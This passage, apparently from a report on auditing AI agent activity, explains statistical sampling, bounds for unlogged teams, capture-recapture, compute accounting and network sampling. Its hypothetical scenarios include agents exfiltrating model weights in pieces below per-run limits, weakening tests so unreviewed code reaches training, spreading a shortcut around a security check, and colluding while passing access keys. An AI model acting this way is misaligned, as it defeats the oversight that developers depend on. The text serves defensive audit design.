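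Before choosing a sample size, the auditor has to decide how many bad runs would matter. Nuclear inspectors make the same decision when they check a country's declared stocks. Krieger and Burr's *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* explains that the International Atomic Energy Agency judges a sample by its chance of including at least one defective item when there are enough defects to supply a significant quantity of nuclear material. An auditor could apply the same test to stolen weights. If limits on outgoing data meant that agents needed at least 100 runs to copy a whole model out of the company, a random sample of 29,500 transcripts would have a 95% chance of including at least one of those runs. If agents needed only one run, a sample of that size would be very unlikely to include it, and random sampling would be nearly useless.

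A rule that auditors must read a fixed percentage of the records is a poor substitute for this reasoning. The International Plant Protection Convention, which sets standards for inspecting plant shipments, explains in *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2008) that sampling the same percentage gives different levels of confidence for shipments of different sizes. Suppose one run in 1,000 is bad and the auditor must read 2% of the transcripts. At the example developer, the auditor would read 20,000 transcripts and almost certainly find a bad run. A small developer with 10,000 runs would have only ten bad ones, and an auditor reading 200 transcripts would have an 18% chance of finding any.

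### What a clean sample shows

An auditor who reads *n* transcripts and finds no violations can run the calculation backwards. If the true rate were *p*, and the sample were a small part of the log, the chance of a clean sample would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Rates that would make this chance less than 5% are hard to reconcile with what the auditor saw, so the upper limit comes from

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so the limit is about 3/*n*, which is called the "rule of three". *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule, for samples of more than 30 patients, to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular serious complication in their own operations.

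An auditor who finds no violations in 3,000 random transcripts can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. At the example developer, that limit corresponds to 1,000 violations a month. The probability that the rate is below 0.1% also depends on what the auditor had reason to believe beforehand, so 95% confidence does not mean a 95% chance. The 0.1% is an upper limit, and the actual rate may be zero. An auditor who used the limit to predict 1,000 violations next month, to be cautious, could overestimate the number, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) warns that this sort of caution can backfire in later calculations.

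The same arithmetic applies to tests of AI models. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that a model that produces harmful output in 1 of every 100 trials has less than a 5% chance of getting through 299 trials without producing any. For a rate of 1 in 1,000 it takes 2,995 trials, and for 1 in 10,000 it takes 29,956. The largest of the eight test sets in the paper has 2,100 items. Kaur concludes that such tests are good evidence about common harms and very weak evidence about rare ones, which seems right for any method that relies on independent random trials. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) similarly calculate that 59 clean agent transcripts are enough to rule out a violation rate of 5%, or 119 if the reader misses half of the violations.

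### Why runs from the same team count for less

Drawing at random from the whole log can be impractical because each team may have its own tools and jargon, so an auditor may prefer to pick ten teams and get to know them well. But runs from one team tend to resemble each other, since they share instructions, permissions and kinds of task. Once the auditor has read 100 runs from one team, another run from that team adds less information than one from an unfamiliar team would.

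Statisticians measure this resemblance with the intraclass correlation, written here as *r*. It is the share of all the variation between runs that comes from differences between teams:

*r* = (variance between teams)/(variance between teams + variance within teams).

If *r* is 0, two runs from the same team are no more alike than two runs from different teams. If *r* is 1, every run in a team has the same outcome, so an auditor learns as much from reading one as from reading them all.

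Suppose the auditor takes *m* runs from a team. If the runs were independent, the variance of their average would be σ²/*m*, where σ² is the variance of a single run. But each run is correlated with the *m* − 1 others, and this raises the variance to

(σ²/*m*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*].

The expression in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the number of independent runs that would be equally informative.

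If *r* is 0.1 and an auditor reads transcripts of 2,000 runs at the example developer, 200 from each of ten randomly chosen teams, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9, so the sample is worth about 96 independent runs. This figure is slightly too low, because the ten teams are a quarter of the company and differences between teams add uncertainty only about the other three quarters. Correcting for this raises the figure to about 126.

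The other auditor takes 50 runs from each of the 40 teams. The design effect does not apply to this sample, because it accounts for the error from picking unusual teams by chance, and this auditor samples every team. The remaining error comes from variation within teams, which is 90% of the total variation, so the 2,000 runs give an estimate about as precise as 2,000/0.9, or 2,222, runs drawn at random from the whole log.

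By the same reasoning, the table gives the margin of error for other ways of dividing up the 2,000 transcripts when a behaviour occurs in 5% of runs.

| Teams sampled | Runs per team | Equivalent independent runs, from the design effect | After correcting for the share of teams sampled | Margin on a 5% rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 400 | 49 | 56 | ±5.7 |
| 10 | 200 | 96 | 126 | ±3.8 |
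| 20 | 100 | 183 | 339 | ±2.3 |
| 40 | 50 | does not apply | 2,222 | ±0.9 |

The margin for five teams includes rates below zero, a sign that the usual formula does not work here. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compared several ways of calculating margins from clustered test results. Only a method that modelled the clusters explicitly was reliable at every sample size.

Reading more runs from the same ten teams barely helps. If the auditor read all 250,000 of their runs, the uncorrected figure would rise from 96 to just under 100, because runs from ten teams can never provide more information than 10/*r* independent runs. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same conclusion about testing agents. When results vary much more between tasks than between repeated attempts at one task, running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard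 error 68% lower than running ten tasks 40 times each.

All of this depends on *r*, and the published values cover a wide range. Stevenson gives 0 to 0.05 as typical for diseases that do not spread between individuals. In tests of AI the values tend to be much higher:

- *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) attributes about 39% of the variation in agents' scores to differences between set-ups.
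- Mustahsan and colleagues found values between 0.30 and 0.77 for repeated attempts by an agent at the same question.
- In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test about maintaining industrial machines, questions generated from the same rule had an *r* of about 0.9, which made the whole set worth only about 130 independent questions.

The figure for set-ups is probably the closest comparison, since teams also differ in how they set up their agents. But it comes from test scores, and the value for rule-breaking inside a company could be very different. If *r* were 0.01, the ten-team sample would be equivalent to 669 independent runs before the correction, but if *r* were 0.39, it would be equivalent to only 25. An auditor who has to sample teams should therefore first estimate *r* with a small pilot that covers as many teams as possible.

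Ignoring *r* can make an estimate look far more precise than it is. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recalculated the standard errors for a reading test that asks many questions about each passage, and one was three times as large as the simple formula gave. That is equivalent to losing almost nine tenths of the questions. In a study of preventable harm in Swedish hospitals, described in *Standard Elements in Studies of Adverse Events and Medical Error (SESAME)*, researchers expected a rate of 5% and chose 2,000 patient records, from 28 of the country's 72 hospitals, for a margin of one percentage point. The simple formula already requires 1,825 records, so their sample allowed for a design effect of only about 1.1.

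An auditor estimating a company-wide rate can therefore often improve the estimate more by sampling more teams than by reading more transcripts. Adding a team takes more work, though, because the auditor has to arrange more permissions and learn another set of tools.

### When one team commits all the violations

Suppose 100 of the month's million runs are violations and one team committed them all. An auditor who reads every run from ten randomly chosen teams would, as before, miss that team three times out of four. Drawing 29,500 runs at random from the whole log would give the auditor a 95% chance of finding a violation. Similarly, according to a comment on the plant-inspection standard, published by IPPC, the sample size inspectors need does not depend on how pests are clustered if they draw units at random from the whole shipment.

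Spreading the sample across teams stops helping when violations are rarer and the sample is small. Suppose the team committed only 20 violations. An auditor who takes 50 runs from each of the 40 teams has a 3.9% chance of finding one, and an auditor who takes 200 runs from each of ten teams has a 3.7% chance. Spreading the sample guarantees that it includes the right team, but 50 of that team's 25,000 runs will almost certainly all be clean. For a 95% chance of finding a violation, the auditor would need a random sample of about 139,000 runs from across the company. If an employee had identified the team, about 3,500 of its runs would be enough.

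A company-wide limit can also hide one team's high violation rate. If the auditor takes 50 runs from each team and all 2,000 are clean, the rule of three puts the company's rate below 0.15%, or 1,500 violations a month. One team could have committed all 1,500, which would be 6% of its runs.

An auditor who wants to rule this out has to make a separate claim about each of the 40 teams, and each claim could be wrong. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) handles this kind of problem by dividing the permitted risk of error equally among the claims. To show that every team's rate is below 1%, with a total risk of 5%, the auditor allows a risk of 0.125% per team and needs n clean runs from each, where 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.00125. This works out to 666 runs per team, or 26,640 across the company, compared with 299 for the same claim about the company as a whole.

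## Estimating activity the auditor cannot reach

Suppose 36 of the example developer's 40 teams now send their transcripts to the central log. The other four teams produce 100,000 runs a month that the auditor cannot read. Random draws from the log still give a good estimate for the 36 teams, but not for the whole company, however many transcripts the auditor draws.

### Why a larger sample does not help

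*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with official counts of vaccinated adults. One survey collected about 250,000 responses a week from active Facebook users, and by May 2021 its estimate was 17 percentage points too high. A panel of about 1,000 people, recruited by post from a list of addresses, was about four points off. In April the Facebook survey was no more accurate than a simple random sample of ten people would have been. Part of the error arose because people with degrees were overrepresented and were also more likely to be vaccinated. The error had been only a few points in January, so the survey also overstated how fast vaccination was rising.

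The paper splits the error of an average into three factors:

error = *ρ* × √((*N* − *n*)/*n*) × *σ*.

Here *N* is the size of the population, *n* is the number of records observed, *σ* measures how much the quantity varies across the population, and *ρ* is the correlation between a record's value and whether the record is in the data. In a random sample from a large population, *ρ* is very close to zero. When the example developer's log covered only 30 teams and showed violations in 0.1% of runs instead of the true 0.2%, *ρ* was about −0.04. That weak correlation is enough to make an estimate from 750,000 logged runs no more accurate than one from about 2,000 runs drawn at random from the whole company.

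### Worst-case bounds

Econometricians call it an identification problem when uncertainty would remain even with unlimited data of the same kind. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) gives missing outcomes as a simple example, because collecting more records also adds more with the outcome missing.

A quantity is partially identified when the data and assumptions confine it to a range but cannot fix its exact value, however large the sample. Researchers long treated identification as all or nothing, so they had nothing to report when they could not fix a quantity exactly. Manski began formally studying partial identification with missing data in 1989.

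The range for a violation rate takes only a few steps to derive. Let *c* be the coverage, *p* the rate among logged runs and *h* the rate among unlogged runs. The company's true rate is the average of the two, weighted by their shares of the activity:

true rate = *cp* + (1 − *c*)*h*.

The log reveals *p*, and the auditor knows *c* from the number of runs on each side. The log contains no information about *h*, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Putting in those two extremes gives

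*cp* ≤ true rate ≤ *cp* + (1 − *c*).

At the example developer, *c* is 0.9. If 2% of logged runs contain a violation, the true rate lies between 0.9 × 2% = 1.8% and 1.8% + 10% = 11.8%, or 18,000 to 118,000 runs a month. The width of the range is 1 − *c*, the share of activity the auditor cannot see. The unlogged teams could make the true rate at most 0.2 points lower than the logged rate, but up to 9.8 points higher.

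An auditor can use these bounds to compare ways of narrowing the range. After reading 1,000 random transcripts, the auditor has a margin of error of about 0.9 percentage points on *p*, which widens the range to roughly 1.0% to 12.6%. Reading the other 899,000 logged transcripts would narrow it by 1.6 points, while adding just one of the four missing teams to the log would narrow it by 2.5 points.

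Worst-case bounds are often too wide to be useful. The statistician William Cochran, who helped propose a similar approach for survey non-response in 1954, had decided by 1977 that the resulting figures were too large to be useful. But a wide range can still settle a question. If a contract allows violations in up to 15% of runs, the example developer complies even in the worst case. If the limit is 3%, the auditor needs either more access or an assumption about the unlogged teams.

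### Assumptions that narrow the range

The strongest common assumption is that records are missing at random, meaning that whether a run is in the log has nothing to do with whether it contains a violation. Then *h* equals *p*, apart from chance differences, and the estimate is 2%. This assumption would be reasonable if someone had chosen the four unlogged teams at random. Manski considers it rarely credible when the data were not collected by a random procedure. His "Law of Decreasing Credibility" is that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible.

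Weaker assumptions can still remove much of the range. Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, studied a case with far lower coverage than any serious audit would have. By 6 April 2020, about 0.5% of people in Illinois had been tested, so with no assumptions the possible infection rates spanned more than 99 percentage points. They then assumed that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested people. Testing rules supported this because they generally required symptoms or contact with a known case. The range fell to between 0.1% and 51.7%. It stayed wide partly because the tests missed some infections, and the paper assumed that 10% to 40% of people who tested negative were infected.

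The same reasoning would apply at the example developer if it had started by logging its riskiest teams. If the four teams are not logged because their work is unusual, this reasoning may shift the estimate in the wrong direction.

The auditor could instead assume that the unlogged teams are no worse than the worst logged team. If that team breaks the rule in 8% of its runs, the upper limit becomes 1.8% + 0.1 × 8% = 2.6%. Lists of each team's tools, permissions and typical tasks could support this assumption, because they would show whether the unlogged teams do anything that none of the 36 logged teams does. Even if the company had picked the four unlogged teams at random, the worst team in the company would have a one-in-ten chance of being among them. But the limit would still hold as long as the four teams' combined rate was no more than 8%.

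Alternatively, the auditor could assume that the unlogged rate is at most *k* times the logged average. The upper limit is then

*cp* + (1 − *c*)*kp*,

or 2.4% when *k* is 3. The best support for a value of *k* is a measurement of some previously unlogged teams. Say that six teams joined the log last month and turned out to have twice the average rate. This makes a *k* of 3 plausible for the remaining four, unless the teams with most to hide join last. A short period of temporary logging in one of the four would be better evidence.

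A sensitivity analysis reports how the conclusion changes with the assumption:

| Assumption about the four unlogged teams' combined rate | Possible rate for the company | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% to 11.8% | None needed |
| At most 10 times the logged average | 1.8% to 3.8% | Rough knowledge of the teams' work |
| No higher than in the worst logged team (8%) | 1.8% to 2.6% | Similar tools, permissions and tasks |
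| At most 3 times the logged average | 1.8% to 2.4% | Measurements of teams that recently joined the log |
| No higher than the logged average | 1.8% to 2.0% | A policy of logging the riskiest teams first |
| Equal to the logged average | 2.0% | Random choice of the teams to log |

The auditor can also calculate how large *k* must be to change the conclusion. With a contract limit of 3%, the company complies unless *k* is above 6, which would mean that the unlogged teams break the rule in more than 12% of their runs. A reader who knows the company can judge whether that is plausible without agreeing on a best guess for *k*.

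Manski and Molinari object to the usual form of sensitivity analysis, in which researchers compute an exact estimate under each of several strong, unrealistic assumptions. If an auditor did this and got 1.9%, 2.0% and 2.1%, the agreement would show only that the three assumptions were similar. The auditor can avoid this problem by starting with no assumptions and adding them one at a time.

Sometimes the auditor can combine ranges from different periods. Suppose that a month earlier the log covered only 30 teams, and 4% of their runs had violations. The range for that month is 3% to 28%. If the company's true rate was the same in both months, it must lie where the two ranges overlap, between 3% and 11.8%. The earlier log is less complete, but it gives the higher lower limit. If the ranges had not overlapped, the rate must have changed.

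### Two sources that overlap

Worst-case bounds treat everything outside the log as unknown, but the auditor may have a separate source that records some of the same incidents. The auditor could then use capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and count how many marked fish turn up in the next catch.

Imagine that the example developer's monitoring software found 80 incidents last month, that staff reported 60, and that 48 incidents appear on both lists. Staff therefore reported 48 of the 80 incidents that the monitor had found, or 60%. If staff were equally likely to report the incidents that the monitor missed, their 60 reports are 60% of all incidents, and the total is

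80 × 60/48 = 100.

The two lists together contain 92 different incidents, so about eight are on neither. Statisticians call this method the Lincoln-Petersen estimator. It requires the two sources to be independent, meaning that an incident on one list is no more or less likely than any other to be on the other. *drpop* (2021), a paper on software for such estimates, points out that every method of this kind needs some assumption that limits the dependence between lists.

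Real sources often find the same easy cases. Suppose the true total is 200 incidents, half of them easy to notice and half hard. The monitor finds 70 easy incidents and 10 hard ones, while staff report 50 easy and 10 hard, so the lists again have 80 and 60 entries. If the sources are independent within each group, they share 35 easy incidents and one hard one, and the estimate is 80 × 60/36, or about 133. The estimate is too low because the monitor's list consists mostly of easy incidents, which staff are also more likely to report. Staff therefore appear to catch 45% of all incidents when they catch only 30%. Such overlap is common in disease surveillance, according to *On the estimation of population size from a post-stratified two sample capture-recapture* (2017).

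An auditor who can tell easy incidents from hard ones can estimate each group separately. In this example, the estimates are 70 × 50/35 = 100 easy incidents and 10 × 10/1 = 100 hard ones, which are both correct. But the estimate for hard incidents depends on the single case that both sources found, and would have been 50 if they had both found two. Estimating the groups separately does not help with incidents that neither source could ever detect, because the original counts of 80, 60 and 48 are equally likely whether there are no such incidents or a thousand.

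Communication between the sources can make the estimate too low or too high. If the monitor alerts staff, who then file a report, the overlap grows and the estimate falls. If staff don't report what the monitor has already flagged, the overlap shrinks and the estimate rises. The safest source to pair with a monitor is a random sample of transcripts that the auditor reads without seeing the alerts, because random selection makes the sample independent of the monitor, though the sample covers only logged runs.

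Staff reports can help the auditor estimate incidents in teams whose activity isn't logged. If staff report 60% of the incidents that the monitor finds in the logged teams, and report six incidents from the four unlogged teams, the auditor can estimate that the unlogged teams had about ten. This assumes that people in the unlogged teams report incidents as readily as people in the logged teams.

### Control totals and compute accounting

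A control total is an independently known total for a whole company, such as an AI developer's chip capacity, energy use or spending on computing. An auditor compares it with the sum of the disclosed parts, and the difference is an upper limit on what was not disclosed.

Suppose the example developer has 10,000 AI chips, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the company discloses work that used 6.84 million, 360,000 chip-hours, or 5%, remain unexplained. A training run that needs 3 million chip-hours cannot have fit into that month's remainder, although it could be spread across the remainders of nine months. If an agent run uses half a chip-hour on average, one month's remainder could hold 720,000 undisclosed agent runs. Total chip-hours therefore put a useful limit on large training runs but almost no limit on agent runs, and they don't limit acts that take little computing,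 such as copying a file.

Researchers call this method compute accounting. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how a developer could use it to prove a negative claim, such as having trained no model above a certain size. The developer would account for all of its data centres' capacity and show that none of the work contributed to such a model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) observes that if the auditor knows how many chips there are and that they ran almost continuously, the developer's reported workloads can add up to the total computation only if it discloses all of them.

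In practice, honest accounts may not add up either. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud companies calculate each customer's computing as

peak speed × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips,

and check the sum against the chip-hours they billed. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips actually reach. If the true figure is 40% and the company assumes 35%, its total is too low by an eighth, which is more than the whole 5% remainder in the example. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives another cause. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run that a company declares as 10²⁵ operations may really have taken 1.5 × 10²⁵. Counters built into the chips would avoid some of this guesswork, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that no working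 prototypes exist.

Energy is attractive as a control total because an outside meter can measure it. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much hidden computing a power reading leaves possible. In simplified form, energy alone limits it to

(uncertainty in the energy of declared work + uncertainty in overhead) / (least energy per hidden operation).

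The numerator is very uncertain. On the Nvidia A100 chip, the energy per operation varied about 25-fold with the number format and the data. The paper therefore assumed that the auditor could confirm the format of the declared work. Even then, the auditor could not use the reading to rule out hidden work equal to between 0.41 and 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity. The upper figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster number format than declared work.

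When all the extra restrictions the paper considers are applied together, the upper figure falls to 0.059. Most of the improvement comes from re-running the declared work on the auditor's own hardware and from assuming that hidden work resembles one of two measured workloads. Re-running helps only if the auditor also knows how fast the company's chips ran, and no deployable method measures that yet. The measurements come from one chip model, and Kimpson and colleagues have no version of the limit for a whole data centre.

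Electrical measurements are better at showing what kind of work a chip is doing than how much. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current drawn by one chip for 23.4 hours and trained a detector only on examples of permitted work. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of five-second windows that contained undeclared training, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. In continuous monitoring, it caught all 188 test episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds.

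This result is strong, but it comes from one chip running a small model. It also depends on a good reference recording of permitted work. When the recording lacked idle periods, the monitor signalled an alarm during almost all idle time, which made the fault obvious. But the monitor could miss undeclared training, with no sign of a fault, if the recording had also contained such training.

### Checking samples of the disclosed records

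Compute accounting also requires the disclosed work to be genuine, because a company could hide one training run by overstating the compute used in another. An auditor can test this by repeating parts of the disclosed run. In *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), the company saves its training records and secures them with cryptographic codes that would reveal later changes. The auditor then picks training steps at random, restores the nearest earlier saved state and repeats the calculation to check whether the result matches the records.

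The chance of catching a false record is calculated the same way as for drawing transcripts. If an auditor checks 10 steps in a run of 200, the chance of catching at least one bad step is 5% when there is one, 22.8% when there are five, and 40.9% when there are ten. To improve on this, Xia and colleagues concentrated on steps with unusual changes in the training error or in the model's weights. In their tests, these included 9 of 15 steps with an altered learning rate, which sets how far each step changes the model, but only 1 of 15 steps that the company had skipped.

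For two kinds of altered learning rate, an audit designed for a 90% chance of selecting an altered step took 49% and 67% less time than one with uniform sampling. When none of the skipped steps were in the suspicious group, the audit took 38% longer. The researchers decided how many steps to check using the positions of the bad steps, which a real auditor would not know.

Repeating the work can take little extra computing. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) reports methods that add as little as 1.3% to the computing used in a training run. For finished models answering requests, *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) estimates that checking a sample would take about 0.001% of the daily computing of a service the size of OpenRouter, which passes users' requests to many models. The estimate rises to 0.16% for a larger sample of much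 longer texts. All these methods test records that the company has supplied, so an auditor can detect a training run with no records only as a gap in a control total.

### "We saw 95%, so the estimate is sound"

An auditor who makes this argument has to say what the 95% is a share of. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for example, the agents in the dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant message-board activity, but the dataset included only slightly over 90% of it.

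Suppose the example developer's log covers 38 of its 40 equally active teams, so it really does include 95% of runs, and the auditor reads every logged transcript. If agents change code without human review in 20% of logged runs, the worst-case range for the whole company is 19% to 24%. For most purposes, that range is narrow enough for the argument to hold without any assumption about the two missing teams.

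The estimate is weaker for a violation that occurs in 0.1% of logged runs. If the missing teams account for 5% of all runs, the company's rate could be anywhere from 0.095% to 5.095%, a more than 50-fold range. The auditor can still defend an estimate near 0.1% by making a moderate assumption about the missing teams. If they broke the rule ten times as often as the others, the company's rate would be 0.145%. Their rate would have to be 21 times as high to double the estimate. Whether the estimate is sound depends on the evidence that the missing teams are not that different.

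The argument fails when the auditor wants to claim that something never happened. Suppose the auditor began with a 10% suspicion that one agent run had copied the model's weights out of the company, and found no such run in a log covering 95% of runs. If the copying was equally likely to occur in any run, the suspicion should fall to about 0.6%. But if an agent that copied the weights would have had an 80% chance of being in one of the two unlogged teams, perhaps because only they can reach the weights directly, the suspicion should fall only to about 8%.

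A suitable control total would help more here than another 1% of the transcripts. If an uncompressed copy of the weights is 1,000 gigabytes, and independent network records show that the two unlogged teams sent only 200 gigabytes out of the company all month, neither team can have sent a complete uncompressed copy over that network.

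## Behaviour spread across several agents or teams

Suppose the example developer bars each agent run from sending more than 10 gigabytes out of the company. One hundred agents each send a different 10-gigabyte piece of the model's 1,000 gigabytes of weights. An auditor who checks each transcript against the rule finds no violation, although a complete copy of the model has left the company. The auditor could still discover the copying from a control total for outgoing data, because the pieces add up to 1,000 gigabytes, but many other kinds of joint behaviour have no such total.

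### How every part can pass and the whole fail

Separate teams' decisions can combine in a similar way. Suppose the example developer wants a person to check every code change before it affects a new model's training. The tools team lets agents change shared code without human review if the change passes automated tests, because it believes the training team reviews the code before using it. The testing team lets agents rewrite outdated tests, because it believes people review the code anyway. The training team installs the latest shared code every night, because it believes the tools team has reviewed it.

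An auditor who examines each team separately finds nothing wrong. The tools team can show that every change passed the tests, the testing team has a recorded reason for every rewritten test, and the training team installed only code that had passed. Yet an agent could weaken a test in the afternoon, add a harmful change in the evening and have it running in the training system by morning, without any person reviewing it. Assuming that a system is safe because each part is safe is one of the abstraction errors that Brundage and colleagues describe.

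Comparing the teams in pairs might not reveal the fault either, because the first two teams' practices would be harmless if the training team did review the code. The 40 teams form 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three, too many to examine one by one. The auditor would do better to follow a few code changes from the agent that wrote them to the system that runs them, and ask at each step who checked what.

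Agents can also produce joint behaviour that nobody decided on. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) studies groups of agents with the same model and instructions, so any structure in the group's behaviour must come from who receives information from whom. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) examines what an observer has to measure in a single agent to predict the group. The prediction depends partly on whether an agent responds to the number or the share of its contacts who do something. Suppose a shortcut around a security check is spreading. Agent A has 5 contacts, 2 of whom use the shortcut, and agent B has 50 contacts, 5 of whom use it. If agents copy a practice once three contacts use it, only B will copy the shortcut, but if the threshold is 30% of contacts, only A will. An auditor could measure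 this response by testing one agent, but would still need to know which agents are in contact with each other to predict how far the shortcut will spread.

An auditor who reads every transcript may still miss deliberate coordination. In one test environment described in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026), the agents put their coordination into words in only 2 of 229 episodes of collusion.

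### What sampling does to relations

A random 10% sample of agents has a 10% chance of including any particular agent, a 1% chance (0.1 × 0.1) of including both members of a particular pair, and a 0.1% chance of including all members of a particular group of three. In general, a random sample containing a share *p* of the agents includes every member of a given group of *k* with probability *p*ᵏ.

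The auditor can still estimate how many pairs of agents exchanged messages by counting the pairs in the sample and multiplying by 100. If 10,000 pairs exchanged messages and no two pairs share an agent, the sample will contain about 100 of them, and the estimate will usually be within 20% of the truth. But if all 10,000 pairs share one agent, a coordinator that wrote to 10,000 others, the sample will miss the coordinator nine times out of ten and the estimate will be zero. Otherwise, the sample will contain about 1,000 of the pairs and the estimate will be about 100,000. The average over many samples is correct, but each estimate is far from the true number.

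It helps a great deal if each transcript also names the agents that its own agent dealt with. The 10% sample then includes at least one side of 19% of pairs, and the record of one side may be enough. Klusowski and Wu (2018), in *Counting Motifs with Graph Sampling*, calculated what share of a network's members a researcher must sample to count small patterns of links. Let *s* be the number of linked pairs, *d* the largest number of contacts that any member has, and *ε* the acceptable relative error. Apart from constant factors, a researcher who sees only the links between sampled members has to sample a share

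max{1/√(*sε*²), *d*/(*sε*²)}.

A researcher who also sees the sampled members' links to everyone else needs at most

min{1/√(*sε*²), *d*/(*sε*²)}.

With a million linked pairs, at most ten contacts per agent and an acceptable error of 10%, these shares are about 1% and 0.1%. An auditor should therefore ask early whether transcripts name the other party to each exchange, since removing those names could make the necessary sample ten times larger.

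Without the names, even an agent's number of contacts is hard to estimate. *Estimation of Vertex Degrees in a Sampled Network* (2017) is an attempt to improve on scaling up the number observed in samples of this kind, which contain only the links between sampled members. Scaling performs badly for individual agents. An agent with 20 contacts will have two of them in a 10% sample on average, but about 12% of the time it will have none and appear to work alone.

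### Detecting, sizing and reconstructing a group

Detecting a group means establishing that it exists, sizing it means estimating how many agents belong to it, and reconstructing it means working out who the members are and what each did. These tasks require very different amounts of evidence.

Suppose the example developer runs a million agents in a month, each once, and 700 of them form a group that passes access keys among its members. A random 1% sample would include seven members on average, and has a 99.9% chance of including at least one, because the chance of missing all 700 is 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or about 0.09%. But the auditor may see only seven agents, in different teams, each of which used a key it had not been issued. If each member exchanged keys with four others, the group contains 1,400 such pairs, and the sample has only about a one-in-eight chance of including both agents from at least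 one pair.

If the auditor can recognise members from their own transcripts, the sample gives a rough estimate of the group's size. Seven members in a 1% sample suggest a group of 700, with a 95% range of about 280 to 1,440. If only half of the members are recognisable, the estimate falls to about 350. Reconstructing the group requires a much larger sample. The 1% sample identifies only seven of the 700 members, and a random sample would have to include 95% of all agents to contain both ends of 90% of the links.

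Estimating the number of separate groups is also difficult, because leaving out members makes one group look like several. *Estimating the Number of Connected Components in a Graph via Subgraph Sampling* (2018) studies this statistical problem. Suppose 10,000 agents work in 1,000 chains of ten, each passing its work to the next. A 10% sample contains 1,000 agents but only about 90 of the 9,000 links, so the sampled agents appear to form about 910 separate groups, most of them a single agent.

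The auditor can correct for this because each chain has one more agent than it has links, so the number of chains is the number of agents minus the number of links. Multiplying the 90 links by 100 gives an estimate of 9,000, and subtracting that from the 10,000 agents gives 1,000 chains. But the estimated number of links is typically off by about 1,000 due to chance, which makes the answer nearly worthless. If every sampled transcript listed all of its agent's contacts, the typical error would be only about 60.

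For automated monitors of groups, too, detecting collusion is a separate task from identifying the colluders. In the experiments of *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026), several agents discuss a decision and then vote between two options. Some of them may have private instructions to steer the group towards one option without being noticed. The monitor has to decide whether any agents are colluding and, if so, which ones. The paper also tests monitors on groups that only appear to collude, such as agents that coordinate honestly in a private channel or refuse to follow the secret instructions. It finds that a test of a monitor is informative only if it counts both successful and failed attempts at collusion and scores the monitor before the vote.

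Honest groups are likely to far outnumber colluding ones, so even a monitor that rarely flags them by mistake can produce mostly false alarms. If the example developer had 5,000 honest groups of cooperating agents and five colluding ones, a monitor that caught all five and wrongly flagged 2% of the honest groups would produce 105 alarms, 100 of them false.

### Following contacts from one agent to the next

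An auditor can start with a few agents and trace their contacts, then the contacts' contacts, instead of drawing all the transcripts at random. Researchers call this link-tracing, or snowball sampling, and use it to study people who appear on no list, such as those at high risk of HIV. It suits the group of 700 well because a 1% random sample provides about seven starting points inside the group. If chains of recorded contacts connect all the members, the auditor can reach all 700 from any of the seven. The auditor has to tell suspicious contacts from routine ones, or the search will soon spread to most of the company.

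Link-tracing is much less reliable for estimating rates, because it reaches agents with many contacts more often than others. Suppose that 900 agents have two contacts each and 100 agents have 18 each. Each group has 1,800 contacts in total, so an auditor who keeps moving to a randomly chosen contact will spend about half of the visits on the well-connected agents, who are only a tenth of the population. If 40% of the well-connected agents break a rule and 4% of the others do, the true rate is 7.6%, but the auditor will estimate about 22% from the visits.

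The usual correction, the Volz-Heckathorn estimator, gives each visited agent a weight of one divided by its number of contacts:

estimated rate = Σ(*y*ᵢ/*d*ᵢ) / Σ(1/*d*ᵢ).

Here *y*ᵢ is 1 if agent *i* broke the rule and 0 otherwise, and *d*ᵢ is its number of contacts. Of 100 visits, about 50 go to well-connected agents, which have 18 contacts each, and 20 of those visits are to agents that broke the rule. The other 50 or so go to agents with two contacts each, and two of those visits are to agents that broke the rule. The estimate is (20/18 + 2/2)/(50/18 + 50/2), which is 7.6%.

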